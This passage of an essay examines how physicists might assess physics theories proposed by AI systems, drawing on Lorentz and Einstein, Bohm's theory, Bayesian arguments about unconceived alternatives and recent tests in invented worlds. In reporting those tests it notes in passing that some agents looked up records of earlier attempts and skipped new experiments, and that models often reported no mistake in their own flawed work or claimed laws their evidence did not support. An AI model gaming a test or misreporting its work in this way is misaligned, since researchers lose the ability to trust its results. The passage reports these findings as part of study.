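By Earman's principle, Lorentz's theory has the same fault as Newton's. Its laws are the same for all observers in steady motion, but its spacetime contains a special state of rest that the laws never use. In 1908 Hermann Minkowski described a spacetime without this special state. Observers in Minkowski spacetime can disagree about the time t and the distance x between two events, but they agree on c²t² − x².

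The objection that Lorentz's rest frame is surplus has limited force by itself. Adding a claim can never make a theory more probable, so the claim that all laws are Lorentz invariant is at least as probable as the same claim with an ether added. But saying that there is *no* special state of rest also adds a claim that no experiment supports, and probability theory alone does not rank the two additions.

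Michel Janssen has a stronger objection, similar to the case for Copernicus. In the abstract of *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution* (2002), he argues that Lorentz's theory relies on a coincidence. Lorentz proved that the laws of electric and magnetic fields are Lorentz invariant, but to explain why nobody could detect the ether, he had to assume that the laws governing matter are too. Nothing in his theory connects these facts, and his Newtonian space and time would lead one to expect laws with the older symmetry, x′ = x − vt. In special relativity, all the laws are Lorentz invariant because they all apply in Minkowski spacetime.

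Physicists later discovered the strong and weak nuclear forces, whose laws are also Lorentz invariant. Suppose a follower of Lorentz had given each new force an independent 50% chance of sharing the symmetry, while a follower of Einstein was certain that each would. The two discoveries would then favour Einstein's theory by 4 to 1. The follower of Lorentz could have stipulated in advance that every force has the symmetry, but that would have lowered the prior probability of Lorentz's theory, as Ptolemy's rule about the epicycles did for his.

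Janssen (2008), in *Drawing the Line Between Kinematics and Dynamics in Special Relativity*, adds further examples. In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau found that moving water carries light along with only part of its own speed. Light travels at c/n in still water, where n is about 4/3, and water flowing at speed v adds only v(1 − 1/n²) to that, so a flow of 7 metres a second adds about 3. Lorentz derived this from a model of charged particles inside the water. In relativity it follows from the rule for adding any two speeds, a and b:

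combined speed = (a + b) ÷ (1 + ab/c²)

Putting c/n and v into relativity's formula for adding velocities gives Fizeau's result to a very good approximation. As *The origin of the spacetime metric* notes, Einstein was pleased that his explanation required no hypothesis about the liquid. Another of Janssen's examples is a charged capacitor hanging from a wire. In Lorentz's theory, the capacitor's motion through the ether produces an electrical twist, and the forces holding its plates apart happen to cancel that twist exactly.

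Janssen nevertheless thinks that Lorentz had a better case than people usually admit. In *Reassessing Lorentz's theory for the electrodynamics of moving bodies*, he defends Lorentz's main argument for the ether, that a field has to be a state of something. Some philosophers still use this kind of argument to defend the reality of spacetime points, since otherwise nothing would have the field's values. He also denies that Einstein's approach won by being more fruitful, since Lorentz had already used the same symmetry to derive new results in the 1890s. For Janssen, the unexplained coincidence alone makes it irrational to keep Lorentz's interpretation.

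### Explaining from the laws of matter

In 1976 the physicist John Bell recommended a different way of teaching relativity. He imagined an atom with one electron circling a nucleus. If something gently accelerates the nucleus, the ordinary laws of electricity and the correct law for fast-moving electrons imply that the electron's orbit flattens in the direction of motion and that each circuit takes longer. The forces inside the atom cause these changes, and one can calculate them without mentioning Minkowski spacetime.

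Brown and Pooley develop this into an objection to Janssen. A rod cannot detect the geometry of spacetime, so they ask how that geometry could make the forces inside the rod Lorentz invariant. Without an answer, they think, the explanation resembles the one in Molière's play that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. They also argue from Janssen's own position. In 2003 he and Yuri Balashov criticised a modern version of Lorentz's theory for its poor explanations but did not call it incoherent. If that theory is coherent, laws do not have to share the symmetries of spacetime, so specifying the spacetime does not by itself explain why they do.

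Brown and Pooley instead hold that spacetime has Minkowski's geometry because all the laws are Lorentz invariant. They accept that this invariance has no further explanation, because every explanation has to stop somewhere. *Poincare and Special Relativity* (2011) rejects both sides' demand for an explanation, arguing that Einstein's relativity principle needs no support from either geometry or the other laws.

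There may also be a common origin other than spacetime. *A constructive approach to the special theory of relativity* (2009) discusses a possibility Janssen mentions in passing, that all the forces except gravity are forms of a single field. Physicists have already combined electromagnetism and the weak force in one theory. If one theory also covered the strong force, a follower of Lorentz would need far fewer separate assumptions.

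None of this does much to support the ether. Bell's calculation works in any frame, and Brown and Pooley reject a special state of rest as firmly as Janssen does. If the geometry of spacetime only summarises the symmetries of the laws, as they believe, Earman's two sets of symmetries cannot differ, and the geometry cannot include a rest frame that plays no role in the laws. Their objection weakens Janssen's argument against Lorentz but not the argument from surplus structure.

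### When hidden structure becomes useful

Physicists can be wrong about which parts of a theory are surplus. Electromagnetism can be written with or without potentials, and for a long time physicists regarded them as mere calculating devices. In 1959 Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm showed that quantum mechanics predicts a shift in the pattern formed by electrons passing on either side of a shielded magnet, even though the electrons never enter its magnetic field. Experiments confirmed this. The potential still has no single correct value at any point, but its total around a closed loop affects the pattern, and that total can't be worked out from the fields along the electrons' paths.

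The ether's rest frame could have a similar revival. Measurements on widely separated quantum particles show correlations that are hard to explain without some influence travelling faster than light. Bell once suggested that the cheapest way out would be to return to relativity as Lorentz and Poincaré understood it, with a real but hidden state of rest. Some versions of quantum mechanics, such as Bohm's, do use one. (The radiation left over from the early universe also picks out a state of motion, and the solar system moves at about 370 km/s relative to it. But that is motion relative to something in the universe, like the speed of a ship relative to the shore, and the laws do not treat it as special.)

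Undetectable structure can also help people find a theory. According to *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Maxwell developed his theory of fields with the help of imaginary mechanical vortices, which physicists later discarded while keeping his equations. Such cases are a reason to record any structure removed from a theory. They are weak support for any particular undetectable structure, because most of those that people could posit will never become useful.

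### Searching an AI's theory

Suppose an AI studies ten tanks of fluid connected by pipes, and its instruments measure only the flow in each pipe. Its theory gives every tank a hidden "level", and the flow between two tanks is proportional to the difference between their levels. Researchers could search this theory for surplus structure as follows:

1. List the quantities in the theory and mark the measurable ones, in this case the flows.
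2. Look for a change to the other quantities that leaves the laws and every possible measurement as they were. Adding 5 to all the levels does this.
3. Find what the change alters. Here it is the level of each individual tank, so the zero point of the scale is surplus.
4. Restate the theory in terms of what stays the same, the differences between levels, and check that the predictions survive.

The last step makes the theory more complicated. Ten tanks form 45 pairs, so the restated theory has 45 differences in place of 10 levels. It also needs rules to keep the differences consistent, since the difference between tanks A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. With levels, this happens automatically. Researchers could sensibly keep calculating with levels without believing in a true zero, as engineers do with voltages. If they later found a valve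 that opens only when a tank's level passes 20, the zero point would be detectable.

A transformation shows that part of a theory is surplus only if it makes no observable difference and applies to everything. Starting a spring a quarter of a cycle later gives another motion that the laws allow, but anyone watching can see the difference, so the spring's position is not surplus. Passengers in a ship's cabin cannot detect its steady motion without looking outside, but they can see it through a window. Similarly, an AI that has only seen isolated solar systems might leave out a solar system's overall velocity, which astronomers can measure against other stars.

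Computers can do some of this searching. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* describes methods that find or enforce continuous symmetries using Lie derivatives, which measure how fast something changes as its variables shift in a chosen direction. If the rate is zero everywhere, the shift is a symmetry. This test cannot find mirror reflections or swaps, which are not made up of small shifts, and a search may miss a continuous symmetry if it tests the wrong directions. Most existing methods also use symmetry only to help fit data, and do not produce new symmetry principles on which to build a theory.

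When a theory is stored in a neural network's weights, much of the surplus is obvious. Exchanging two units in the same hidden layer, along with all their connections, never changes the output. A layer of 100 units can therefore be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways that compute the same thing. Two networks with very different weights may contain the same theory. Some of the variation among Fu and colleagues' 50 networks was probably of this kind.

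If an AI's theory posits something undetectable, researchers should look at why it can't be detected. In the tank theory, a single law makes the zero point undetectable, and removing the zero point changes little. Lorentz's ether is undetectable only if every force in nature has the same symmetry, and his theory doesn't explain why they all should. A theory that needs a new assumption of this kind for each new force has a worse problem than a theory with one unneeded quantity.

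The accepted theory deserves the same search, since it may contain something undetectable that the AI's theory leaves out. In the usual form of quantum mechanics, the state of a system includes an overall phase, an angle that affects no measurement. Physicists can avoid it by describing states with tables of numbers called density matrices. An AI that used only density matrices would appear to be missing a quantity that textbooks include, but it would not be missing anything that physicists believe is real.

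## Does it matter which theory came first, or that a machine proposed it?

A textbook may include an unneeded quantity, such as the overall phase of a quantum state, only because the first version of the theory had it. Some philosophers think that accidents of timing can also decide which theory scientists accept. An AI's theory will almost always come second, and people may trust it either less or more because a machine proposed it. Neither its timing nor its source makes the theory true or false, but both can affect how strongly its fit with the evidence supports it.

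### Quantum mechanics with definite paths

In October 1927, at the Solvay conference in Brussels, Louis de Broglie presented a theory in which every electron has a definite position at all times and a wave steers it. Wolfgang Pauli objected that the theory could not handle a certain kind of collision. De Broglie had no convincing answer and soon gave up the theory. Five years later, John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule out all theories of this kind. In 1952, David Bohm, who had arrived at the same idea independently, published a fuller version that could handle the kind of collision Pauli had raised. Von Neumann's proof did not rule out Bohm's theory, because it relied on an assumption that such theories need not make.

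Bohm's theory has three parts:

1. A wave obeys Schrödinger's equation, as in standard quantum mechanics.
2. The wave steers the particles. At each point it has a size and a phase, an angle that gives the stage of its cycle. A particle's velocity is (ħ ÷ m) times the rate at which the phase changes with position, where m is the particle's mass and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π.
3. The particles' starting positions are random, with probabilities proportional to the square of the wave's size.

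If the third part is true at the start, the first two keep it true from then on, so the theory always gives the standard probabilities for where particles are. Every measurement ends with something in a particular place, such as a pointer on a dial or a spot on a screen, so the two theories agree on the probability of every result. In the usual textbook account, an electron generally has no position until someone measures it, and the measurement changes the wave at random. In Bohm's theory, nothing happens at random after the start, and the only reason people can't predict the results is that they don't know exactly where the particles began.

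The two accounts differ greatly for the quantum version of the spring. In units where the mass, the stiffness and ħ all equal 1, standard quantum mechanics predicts that measuring the momentum in the lowest energy state will give a random result, on a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.71. In Bohm's theory, the mass is not moving at all in this state, because the phase of the wave function is the same everywhere.

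One way to measure the momentum is to remove the spring and see how far the mass travels. The wave then spreads out and carries the mass with it. A mass that starts at x₀ reaches x₀√(1 + t²) after time t. If it starts at 0.5, it is at about 5.02 after 10 units of time, so it appears to have had a momentum of about 0.5. The starting positions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.71, and so do the apparent momenta. Einstein complained in 1953 about a similar case, in which a particle that ought to bounce between two walls stands still, but no experiment could find it at rest.

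### Could Bohm's theory have won?

James Cushing, a physicist and philosopher, argued in a 1994 book that Bohm's theory could have become the accepted one if events had happened in a different order. Physicists had most of what the theory needed by 1927. Erwin Madelung had rewritten Schrödinger's equation as the flow of a fluid, and Bohm later gave particles the velocity of that fluid. De Broglie had the mathematics needed to answer Pauli's objection. If someone had answered it at the time, Cushing thought, students would have learned that particles have paths. The view of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg would then have looked like a strange later proposal to remove the paths and keep the predictions.

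The main objection is that Bohm's theory is hard to extend to relativity. The velocity of each particle depends on where all the others are at the same moment, however far away. Relativity has no universal "same moment", so the theory needs something like Lorentz's hidden state of rest. It also has trouble with the creation and destruction of particles at high energies. Standard quantum mechanics made quick progress with relativity, and Paul Dirac had a relativistic equation for the electron by 1928. Detlef Dürr and colleagues published versions of Bohm's theory in 2004 in which particles appear and vanish at random moments, but they built these by adapting existing standard theories.

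Cushing's supporters can reply that a follower of Bohm could have used the same wave equations. Standard quantum mechanics doesn't require specifying which events are simultaneous, but it also has some difficulty with relativity because of the correlations between distant particles that led Bell to consider a hidden state of rest.

Relativity is a good reason to prefer the standard theory today, whichever theory came first. But that doesn't show that physicists rejected Bohm's theory because of relativity. Many ignored it or believed that von Neumann had ruled it out. Cushing's claim is plausible for the physics of slow particles in the late 1920s, though it can't be tested. The two theories' predictions may also not match completely. Antony Valentini has proposed that particles in the early universe did not have the usual random positions, and that this could have left traces that astronomers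 might detect.

If order can have this much influence, scientists' acceptance of a theory is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Physicists could test their preference by imagining that the AI's theory had been in textbooks for a century and that someone had just proposed the accepted theory. Any objection to the AI's theory that would no longer apply in that case is based on when the theory was proposed.

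### Theories that past scientists missed

Scientists often argue for a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have considered the true theory. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, Kyle Stanford argued that they often had not. An unconceived alternative is a theory that fits the evidence but that nobody has thought of yet.

Stanford's main examples come from the study of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass the parent's features on to the child. Stanford found no sign that Darwin had considered that parent and child might be alike because the same inherited material produced them both. August Weismann saw this possibility later in the century, but he thought cells become different because each receives only some of the inherited material. He missed the possibility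 that every cell keeps the whole set and uses different parts of it. The evidence available to Darwin and Weismann fitted the later theories just as well. Stanford concluded from a series of such cases that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too.

Spelda and Stritecky, in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?*, review several replies to Stanford. P. D. Magnus argued that scientists use elimination less than Stanford supposes, so the missing theories matter less. Anjan Chakravartty recommended believing only the best-supported parts of a theory, which any successor would probably keep. Spelda and Stritecky consider this a retreat, since it may leave very little to believe. They would rather use machines to look for what people have missed. Stanford's record is about human theorists, and they hope that a learning system without human habits of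 thought would miss different things. Their method would generate possible observations compatible with the evidence, so people would still have to build theories around them.

An AI-generated theory that matches the accepted theory's predictions would support Stanford's argument more directly than the history of biology does, because it would show that physicists had missed at least one theory that fits their present evidence. This assumes that the new theory is neither a translation of the accepted one nor one of Kukla's manufactured rivals. Finding such a theory wouldn't be a reason to believe it, because a third theory that neither people nor the AI have thought of may fit equally well.

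### When a search finds no alternatives

Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger drew a more hopeful conclusion from the lack of known rivals. In their no-alternatives argument, published in 2015, they argued that a long, unsuccessful search for other theories is evidence for the one scientists have. The search is more likely to fail if few alternatives exist, and the fewer there are, the more likely the known theory is to be right.

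In a simplified case, physicists think it equally likely that only one theory meets all their requirements and that ten do. If ten do, each is equally likely to be right.

1. The known theory starts with a probability of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/10, or 55%.
2. Physicists search for years and find no other. If only one theory exists, this was certain to happen. If ten exist, say the chance was 20%.
3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that only one exists rises from 50% to 83%, and the probability that the known theory is right rises to 85%.

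If an AI then finds a second theory, there must be ten theories in total, and the probability that the known theory is right falls from 85% to 10%. The drop is this steep only because the example doesn't allow for two or three theories, but a new rival always removes the argument's main premise.

Dawid and colleagues count theories as different only if they predict different results for some future experiment, and they conclude only that the known theory's predictions will hold up. An empirically equivalent rival to the accepted theory therefore does not undermine their argument, though it remains open which of the two describes the world correctly.

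An AI that searches hard for alternatives and finds none could strengthen the argument. If it had only a 1% chance of missing all nine, its failure would raise the 85% to 99.8%. But this assumes that the AI and the physicists would miss different theories. If the AI misses everything that physicists miss, the figure stays at 85%.

### Making room for a new theory

Bayes' rule shifts probability between theories that are already on a list, but it doesn't cover adding a new one. In 2016, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed a way to do this, using a list that includes an entry for "something unthought of", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. A new theory's probability is subtracted from the catch-all's, so the probabilities of the other theories don't change.

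Suppose the accepted theory has a probability of 0.9 and the catch-all has 0.1. The AI's theory might take 0.06 from the catch-all, which leaves 0.04 for theories that remain unknown. The accepted theory stays at 0.9, so it is 15 times as probable as the AI's theory.

That works only if the initial 0.1 was large enough. Nobody can calculate how well unknown theories fit the evidence, so physicists have to guess. Perhaps they gave the accepted theory and the catch-all 50% each before counting the evidence, and guessed that the evidence was on average one ninth as probable under unknown theories as under the accepted one. The odds for the accepted theory would then be 9 to 1, which gives the 0.9.

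The AI's theory fits exactly as well as the accepted one. Under the physicists' guess, all the unknown theories together had only as much support as a single well-fitting theory with a prior of 5.6% (a ninth of the original 50%). The guess therefore holds if physicists decide that the AI's theory deserved 3 percentage points of that 50%, but was too low if they decide that it deserved 10. The last column of the table assumes that physicists keep the one-ninth guess for the theories that are still unknown.

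| | Before the AI's theory | If it deserved 3% | If it deserved 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted theory | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.6% |
| AI's theory | (not listed) | 5.4% | 15.5% |
| Something unthought of | 10.0% | 4.6% | 6.9% |

If the AI found a rival to the accepted theory in an afternoon, there are probably others that no one has proposed yet. A physicist might reasonably also raise the probability she reserves for these unproposed theories, known as the catch-all.

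Taking the new theory's share from the catch-all also favours whichever theory came first. If the AI's theory had been the accepted one, it would have had 0.9 and today's accepted theory would have received 0.06. Two communities with the same evidence and the same two theories would then hold opposite odds, 15 to 1 and 1 to 15, which differ by a factor of 225. To avoid this, a physicist has to ask what prior she would have given each theory if she had known about both from the start. Wenmackers and Romeijn also describe a more modest approach, which assigns no probability to the catch-all and only compares the listed theories with each other. She can use it to work out that one theory is 15 times as probable as the other, but not whether either is likely to be true.

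### Fitting old data and predicting new data

The accepted theory may have predicted many results before anyone observed them, whereas the AI's theory usually matches them afterwards. Scientists tend to be more impressed when a theory predicts a result than when it fits one already known. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to describe three unknown elements, and chemists found all three within 15 years.

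Dates don't appear in Bayes' rule, and a theory gives the evidence the same probability whichever came first. Timing can still matter indirectly, because someone may have shaped a later theory to fit the evidence. Champion's *Strong Novelty Regained* discusses use novelty, a refinement developed by John Worrall and Michael Gardner. By this standard, an old fact can support a theory as strongly as a new one if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. Astronomers had known about the oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before 1915, but general relativity had no constant that Einstein could adjust to match it.

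Historians often can't tell which facts a theorist used, so Gardner proposed asking which facts the theorist knew. Champion notes that this question is also easier to answer about a neural network, because its training data and design show what information it had. But hardly any published result can count as new for a language model trained on most of the scientific literature.

An AI can also try far more theories than a person can. Suppose it generates a million theories at random and keeps any that match 20 known yes-or-no results. A theory whose predictions are random has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of matching all 20, so on average about one of the million will match by luck. If the surviving theory then predicts ten new results correctly, luck is a poor explanation, because the chance of getting all ten right at random is 1 in 1,024.

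Researchers can check for this kind of luck without a laboratory by calculating what both theories predict for thousands of experiments that nobody has done. A theory that matched by luck will soon disagree with the accepted one, and each disagreement points to an experiment that could help decide between them. If the two theories keep agreeing, luck can't explain the match, although the AI may have built its theory to copy the accepted one's predictions. If the AI's developers also publish how many theories it tried and which constants it adjusted, researchers learn little more from the fact that its theory came later.

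### Why an AI's agreement proves little

If physicists ask an AI which theory it prefers and it picks the accepted one, this is weak support for that theory, because the AI learned physics from people who accept it. Agreement among several AI systems may add little. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) points out that modern language models are closely related because they have all learned from the web, directly or through text that other models produced. Networks that learn only from measurements, like those trained on simulated orbits, are more independent.

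How much an AI's answer supports a theory depends on how much more often the AI would give that answer if the theory were true than if it were false. If the AI gives the accepted theory as its answer 90% of the time when that theory is true and 10% of the time when it is false, its answer multiplies the odds that the theory is true by 9. If it would repeat the textbook 95% of the time in either case, its answer leaves the odds unchanged.

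Champion argues that training on human concepts doesn't prevent an AI from contributing to a new theory. She disagrees with the philosophers Emanuele Ratti and Florian Boge, who think that such concepts limit how novel machine learning results can be. In one of her examples, researchers train a model to predict where an earthquake's aftershocks will occur. They need the concept of an aftershock to label the data, but the label doesn't determine how aftershocks are related to the main earthquake, which is what a new theory would describe.

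### Models that know nothing after a certain date

One way to get more independent evidence is to train a model only on text from before a discovery. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested giving an AI everything people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a similar test based on rediscovering known breakthroughs, and deliberately leave the technical details open.

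The first attempts used small models and mostly failed. Zhang Jiaxin's 2026 article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, describes one by the independent researcher Michael Hla. He trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of phenomena that physicists could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but it did not develop the idea. More often it imitated the phrases of old physics books. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a person in a lift, which helped lead Einstein to general relativity, so even a success would have depended partly on hindsight.

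Levine and colleagues trained a larger model, with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. When they showed it a few example programs in a modern programming language, it could sometimes write a very simple one itself. In one case it turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a small achievement, but the model could not have memorised it from modern code.

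Later knowledge is hard to keep out of a model's training data. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, the same model named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws that he signed, because its training data included some misdated later text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a less visible form of the problem, in which a model may correctly answer a question about an event before its cut-off date only because it has seen a modern account of that event. In physics, a modern introduction to a book from 1890 could reveal which of the book's puzzles turned out to be important.

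These failures are weak evidence of what the best current systems could do. Levine and colleagues estimate that enough historical text exists to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, and today's leading models are far more capable than that. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models cannot make the leap to new axioms at all, because Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by generalising, and nobody can deduce axioms from anything more basic. But this is an argument about the models' design, and GPT-6 Astra's results in invented worlds count against its strongest form, since the model found altered laws that nobody had told it to look for.

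If a date-limited model did reach an accepted theory, that would be valuable evidence, because the model could not have copied the answer. Historians might also use such models to examine claims like Cushing's. If researchers trained many models on physics up to early 1927 and some of them developed something like Bohm's theory, that would suggest that the outcome could have been different. If none did, the models might simply have been too weak.

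### Familiar laws in invented worlds

Another way to separate reasoning from memory is to give an AI evidence that contradicts the physics it learned. Zhang (2026) used three worlds in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. In the first, a force produces speed instead of acceleration, so a block moves at full speed the instant someone pushes it and stops the instant they let go. The second follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster. In the third, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second. The models read 10 to 12 descriptions of each world in everyday language, and had to state its rules without words such as "inertia", make the rules precise and then predict new cases.

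Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts at each world. Together they passed 6 of 15 attempts in each of the first two worlds and none in the third. Some failures had causes other than familiar physics. GPT-5.5 found the right rules for the first world every time but failed three attempts because its list of rules was badly organised. Gemini, however, brought back the usual law, that force produces acceleration, in four of its five attempts.

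The errors in the third world were subtler. In 60 numerical predictions, the models always got the direction of a change right but got its size wrong 23 times, typically by using a relation from ordinary physics. For example, a swing of 10 cm that shrinks by 1% a second is down to 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. Someone who assumes instead that the energy shrinks by 1% a second would get 6.1 cm, because energy depends on the square of the swing. In each world, when a model checked one of its own attempts that contained a mistake, it reported no mistake at least two thirds of the time.

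Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, altered familiar laws more slightly and gave an AI agent tables of measurements. In one case, air resistance grew with speed to the power of 1.6. The agent's own analysis gave a power of about 1.54, but it chose the familiar law, in which resistance is proportional to speed, because it was simpler. That law's predictions were still accurate enough to pass. When Chauhan changed the exponent in the law of gravity from 2 to 2.3, the agent found the new exponent in four of five attempts. In one of them, it rejected 2 because the orbit rotated, the same clue Newton used to support an exponent of 2. Chauhan had completed only two comparison runs with unaltered laws, so these results can't show how strongly the agent favors familiar theories.

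Models can abandon familiar laws when the evidence is clear enough. ARIA, the British research funding agency, built five virtual worlds with about five unfamiliar rules each for *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). In the best of three attempts, GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule in a world of causal relationships. Neither found more than three rules in any of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds. ARIA didn't penalise wrong rules, so these scores are somewhat generous. Early on, some agents looked for the records of previous attempts instead of doing new experiments, which is another way apparently independent results can depend on each other.

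A preference for familiar laws is usually helpful in real science, where those laws have passed many tests. The invented worlds make this preference look more harmful than it is, because the researchers chose laws that differ from the familiar ones. But if an AI seldom departs from the textbook without good reason, its support for the accepted theory is only weak evidence that the theory is right, and people should give more weight to a rival it proposes.

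Some AI systems depart from accepted theory too easily. Yang and colleagues included a room with ordinary physics among their altered ones. An AI judge rejected 36% of the 12 models' reports on this room, either for claiming altered laws that did not exist or for explaining ordinary physics without enough evidence. One model concluded that a grey tile had less friction because a ball travelled further on it, but the ball had already been moving before the push. The judge rejected none of GPT-6 Astra's reports on the room. A rival theory from a system with Astra's record therefore deserves more attention than one from a system that often reports new laws in ordinary events, at least until researchers have examined the theory itself.

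### The case for ignoring origin

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone thinks of a theory, from the context of justification, in which scientists assess it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves, and would have no reason to reject it if the dream story were false. On this view, whether a physicist or a machine proposed a theory makes no difference to whether it is justified.

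A theory can also be right when its author's reasons for it are poor. In Yang and colleagues' altered worlds, Claude Opus 5 named the correct law in about one run in six, but its experiments in those runs never supported everything in its report. Anyone who rejected its laws because of the poor experiments would have rejected some correct ones.

The case for ignoring a theory's origin is strongest when researchers know exactly what the theory implies, what they would have to adjust to make it fit, and how many others the AI tried first. Knowing its source then adds nothing to what they know about whether it is true. In practice, they may not have records of the AI's search, or the theory may be encoded in a network that nobody can interpret. They then have to rely partly on how often the system's earlier theories turned out to be right, as a patient who can't judge a diagnosis relies on the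 doctor's record. A worse record is a reason to trust one AI system less than another system or a physicist, but not to mark down every theory that comes from a machine.

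## Must people understand a theory before accepting it?

Physicists who can't interpret an AI's theory can still judge it by the AI's track record, but some scientists and philosophers would not accept it on that basis. They think a theory no person understands lacks something important, even if all its predictions are right. They may mean that such a theory is less likely to be true, harder to check, or less helpful for finding the next theory. Each claim needs its own argument, and some are much stronger than others.

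### Seeing what follows without calculating

The philosopher Henk de Regt proposed that a theory is intelligible to the scientists who use it if they can recognise some of its characteristic consequences without doing an exact calculation. One of his examples is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. If someone heats a gas in a closed container, the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Someone who had only a table of temperatures and pressures would have to look up that result instead of reasoning their way to it.

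On de Regt's account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with an intelligible theory that fits the observations and is internally consistent. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) explains that intelligibility depends partly on the scientists' own skills and background knowledge. The same theory could therefore be intelligible to a specialist but not to a student. Many scientists find a theory easier to use if they can picture it, but intelligibility doesn't require this.

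Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, think the test could in principle apply to machines because nothing in it refers to human minds. But the condition about exact calculation is hard to apply to a computer, which can always calculate. So they prefer to ask whether a machine can teach the theory to someone else, though they admit that nobody could run such a test on a large scale.

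### Intelligibility and truth

Newton's law of gravity was unintelligible to Christiaan Huygens and Gottfried Leibniz, two of its best-qualified readers. They thought bodies could affect each other only by contact, so a pull across empty space made no sense to them. A century later, physicists used the law comfortably. Training had changed what physicists could understand without affecting whether the law was true.

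Intelligibility is evidence of truth only if true theories are intelligible more often than false ones. We can't test this against history, because people wrote all the theories in the record and seldom proposed one they couldn't use, so there are hardly any unintelligible theories whose success rate we could compare with the rest. There is also no obvious reason why true theories should be simple enough for human memory. Krenn and Champion point out that people look for simplified models because their memory and computing speed are limited, and that a more capable system could develop models beyond human abilities.

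Why a theory is hard to understand can matter. One theory might be a patchwork of thousands of fitted numbers, each covering a few cases, while another has three laws in unfamiliar mathematics. The patchwork's many free parameters already give it a low marginal likelihood, so penalizing it again for being unintelligible would count the same fault twice, and the three laws don't have that fault. Unintelligibility by itself therefore seems to be very weak evidence against a theory.

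### Checking what nobody understands

Physicists can test a prediction without understanding where it came from. For *AI's black box problem*, a July 2026 feature in Physics World, Malone interviewed several who are fairly relaxed about doing so. David Sutherland of the University of Glasgow considers reproducibility more important than interpretability. Admir Greljo of the University of Basel thinks people could check even a fully independent AI scientist by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions. Malone adds that repeating an AI's result may take more than the data and code, since the network's design, its training and the computers it ran on can all affect the outcome.

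Peters (2024) also argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that scientists can trust AI-based results without full transparency. He points out that any conclusion that goes beyond the evidence might be wrong, including those that people reach without AI.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that a model's complexity is not the main obstacle to learning from it. Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain her point in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* with a program that calculates factorials, such as 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. The program could multiply the numbers in sequence, or it could multiply 5 by the factorial of 4, which it would find by multiplying 4 by the factorial of 3, and so on. A scientist who needs factorials gets 120 either way and has no reason to care which method the program uses.

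According to Sullivan, the main limit on understanding is link uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the patterns a model relies on are connected to the thing it predicts. One of her examples is a network that identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Nobody can follow its calculations, but doctors have independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help them understand the disease. Another network predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. It might be relying on hairstyles or poses, and there is little independent evidence that sexual orientation is linked to the face itself. Replacing it with a simpler network would not remove that doubt.

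In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2025) reports that Sullivan compares such networks to the toy models scientists use to explore how something could happen. On Sullivan's view, a network explains only how things could be until researchers establish the link. Jensen treats the networks as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without giving the mechanism behind it, as Kepler's ellipses did before Newton.

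If Sullivan is right, a one-line equation can be more troubling than a large network. If an AI's theory contained a single unfamiliar quantity and nobody knew what it corresponded to in the world, physicists could read every symbol and still have as much link uncertainty as with the photographs of faces.

### Two networks and the orbit of Mars

The view that reliable prediction is enough has a weakness, because tests establish reliability only for the conditions they cover. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, illustrates this with Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. On his account, a system understands some property of the world if it meets these conditions:

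- It contains a model that tracks the property and has not merely memorised the data.
- Stable rules connect the parts of the model to parts of the world.
- The system can use the model to make approximately correct predictions.

Freeborn trained two systems on a small set of Tycho's data, which included 12 oppositions of Mars. The baseline system predicts Mars's position in the sky directly from the date, using one fitted curve for longitude and another for latitude. The Keplerian system uses the date to calculate where Earth and Mars are on their orbits, then calculates the direction in which Mars would appear. Its orbit for Mars is an ellipse with a few adjustable numbers.

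Both systems predicted Mars's position with some success, and Freeborn credits both with some understanding. The Keplerian system also gave Mars an orbital period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity (a measure of how far an ellipse departs from a circle) of 0.096. The modern figures are about 687 days and 0.093. Freeborn had built the ellipse into the system, so the system did not discover it. He argues that Kepler also searched only a limited range of shapes.

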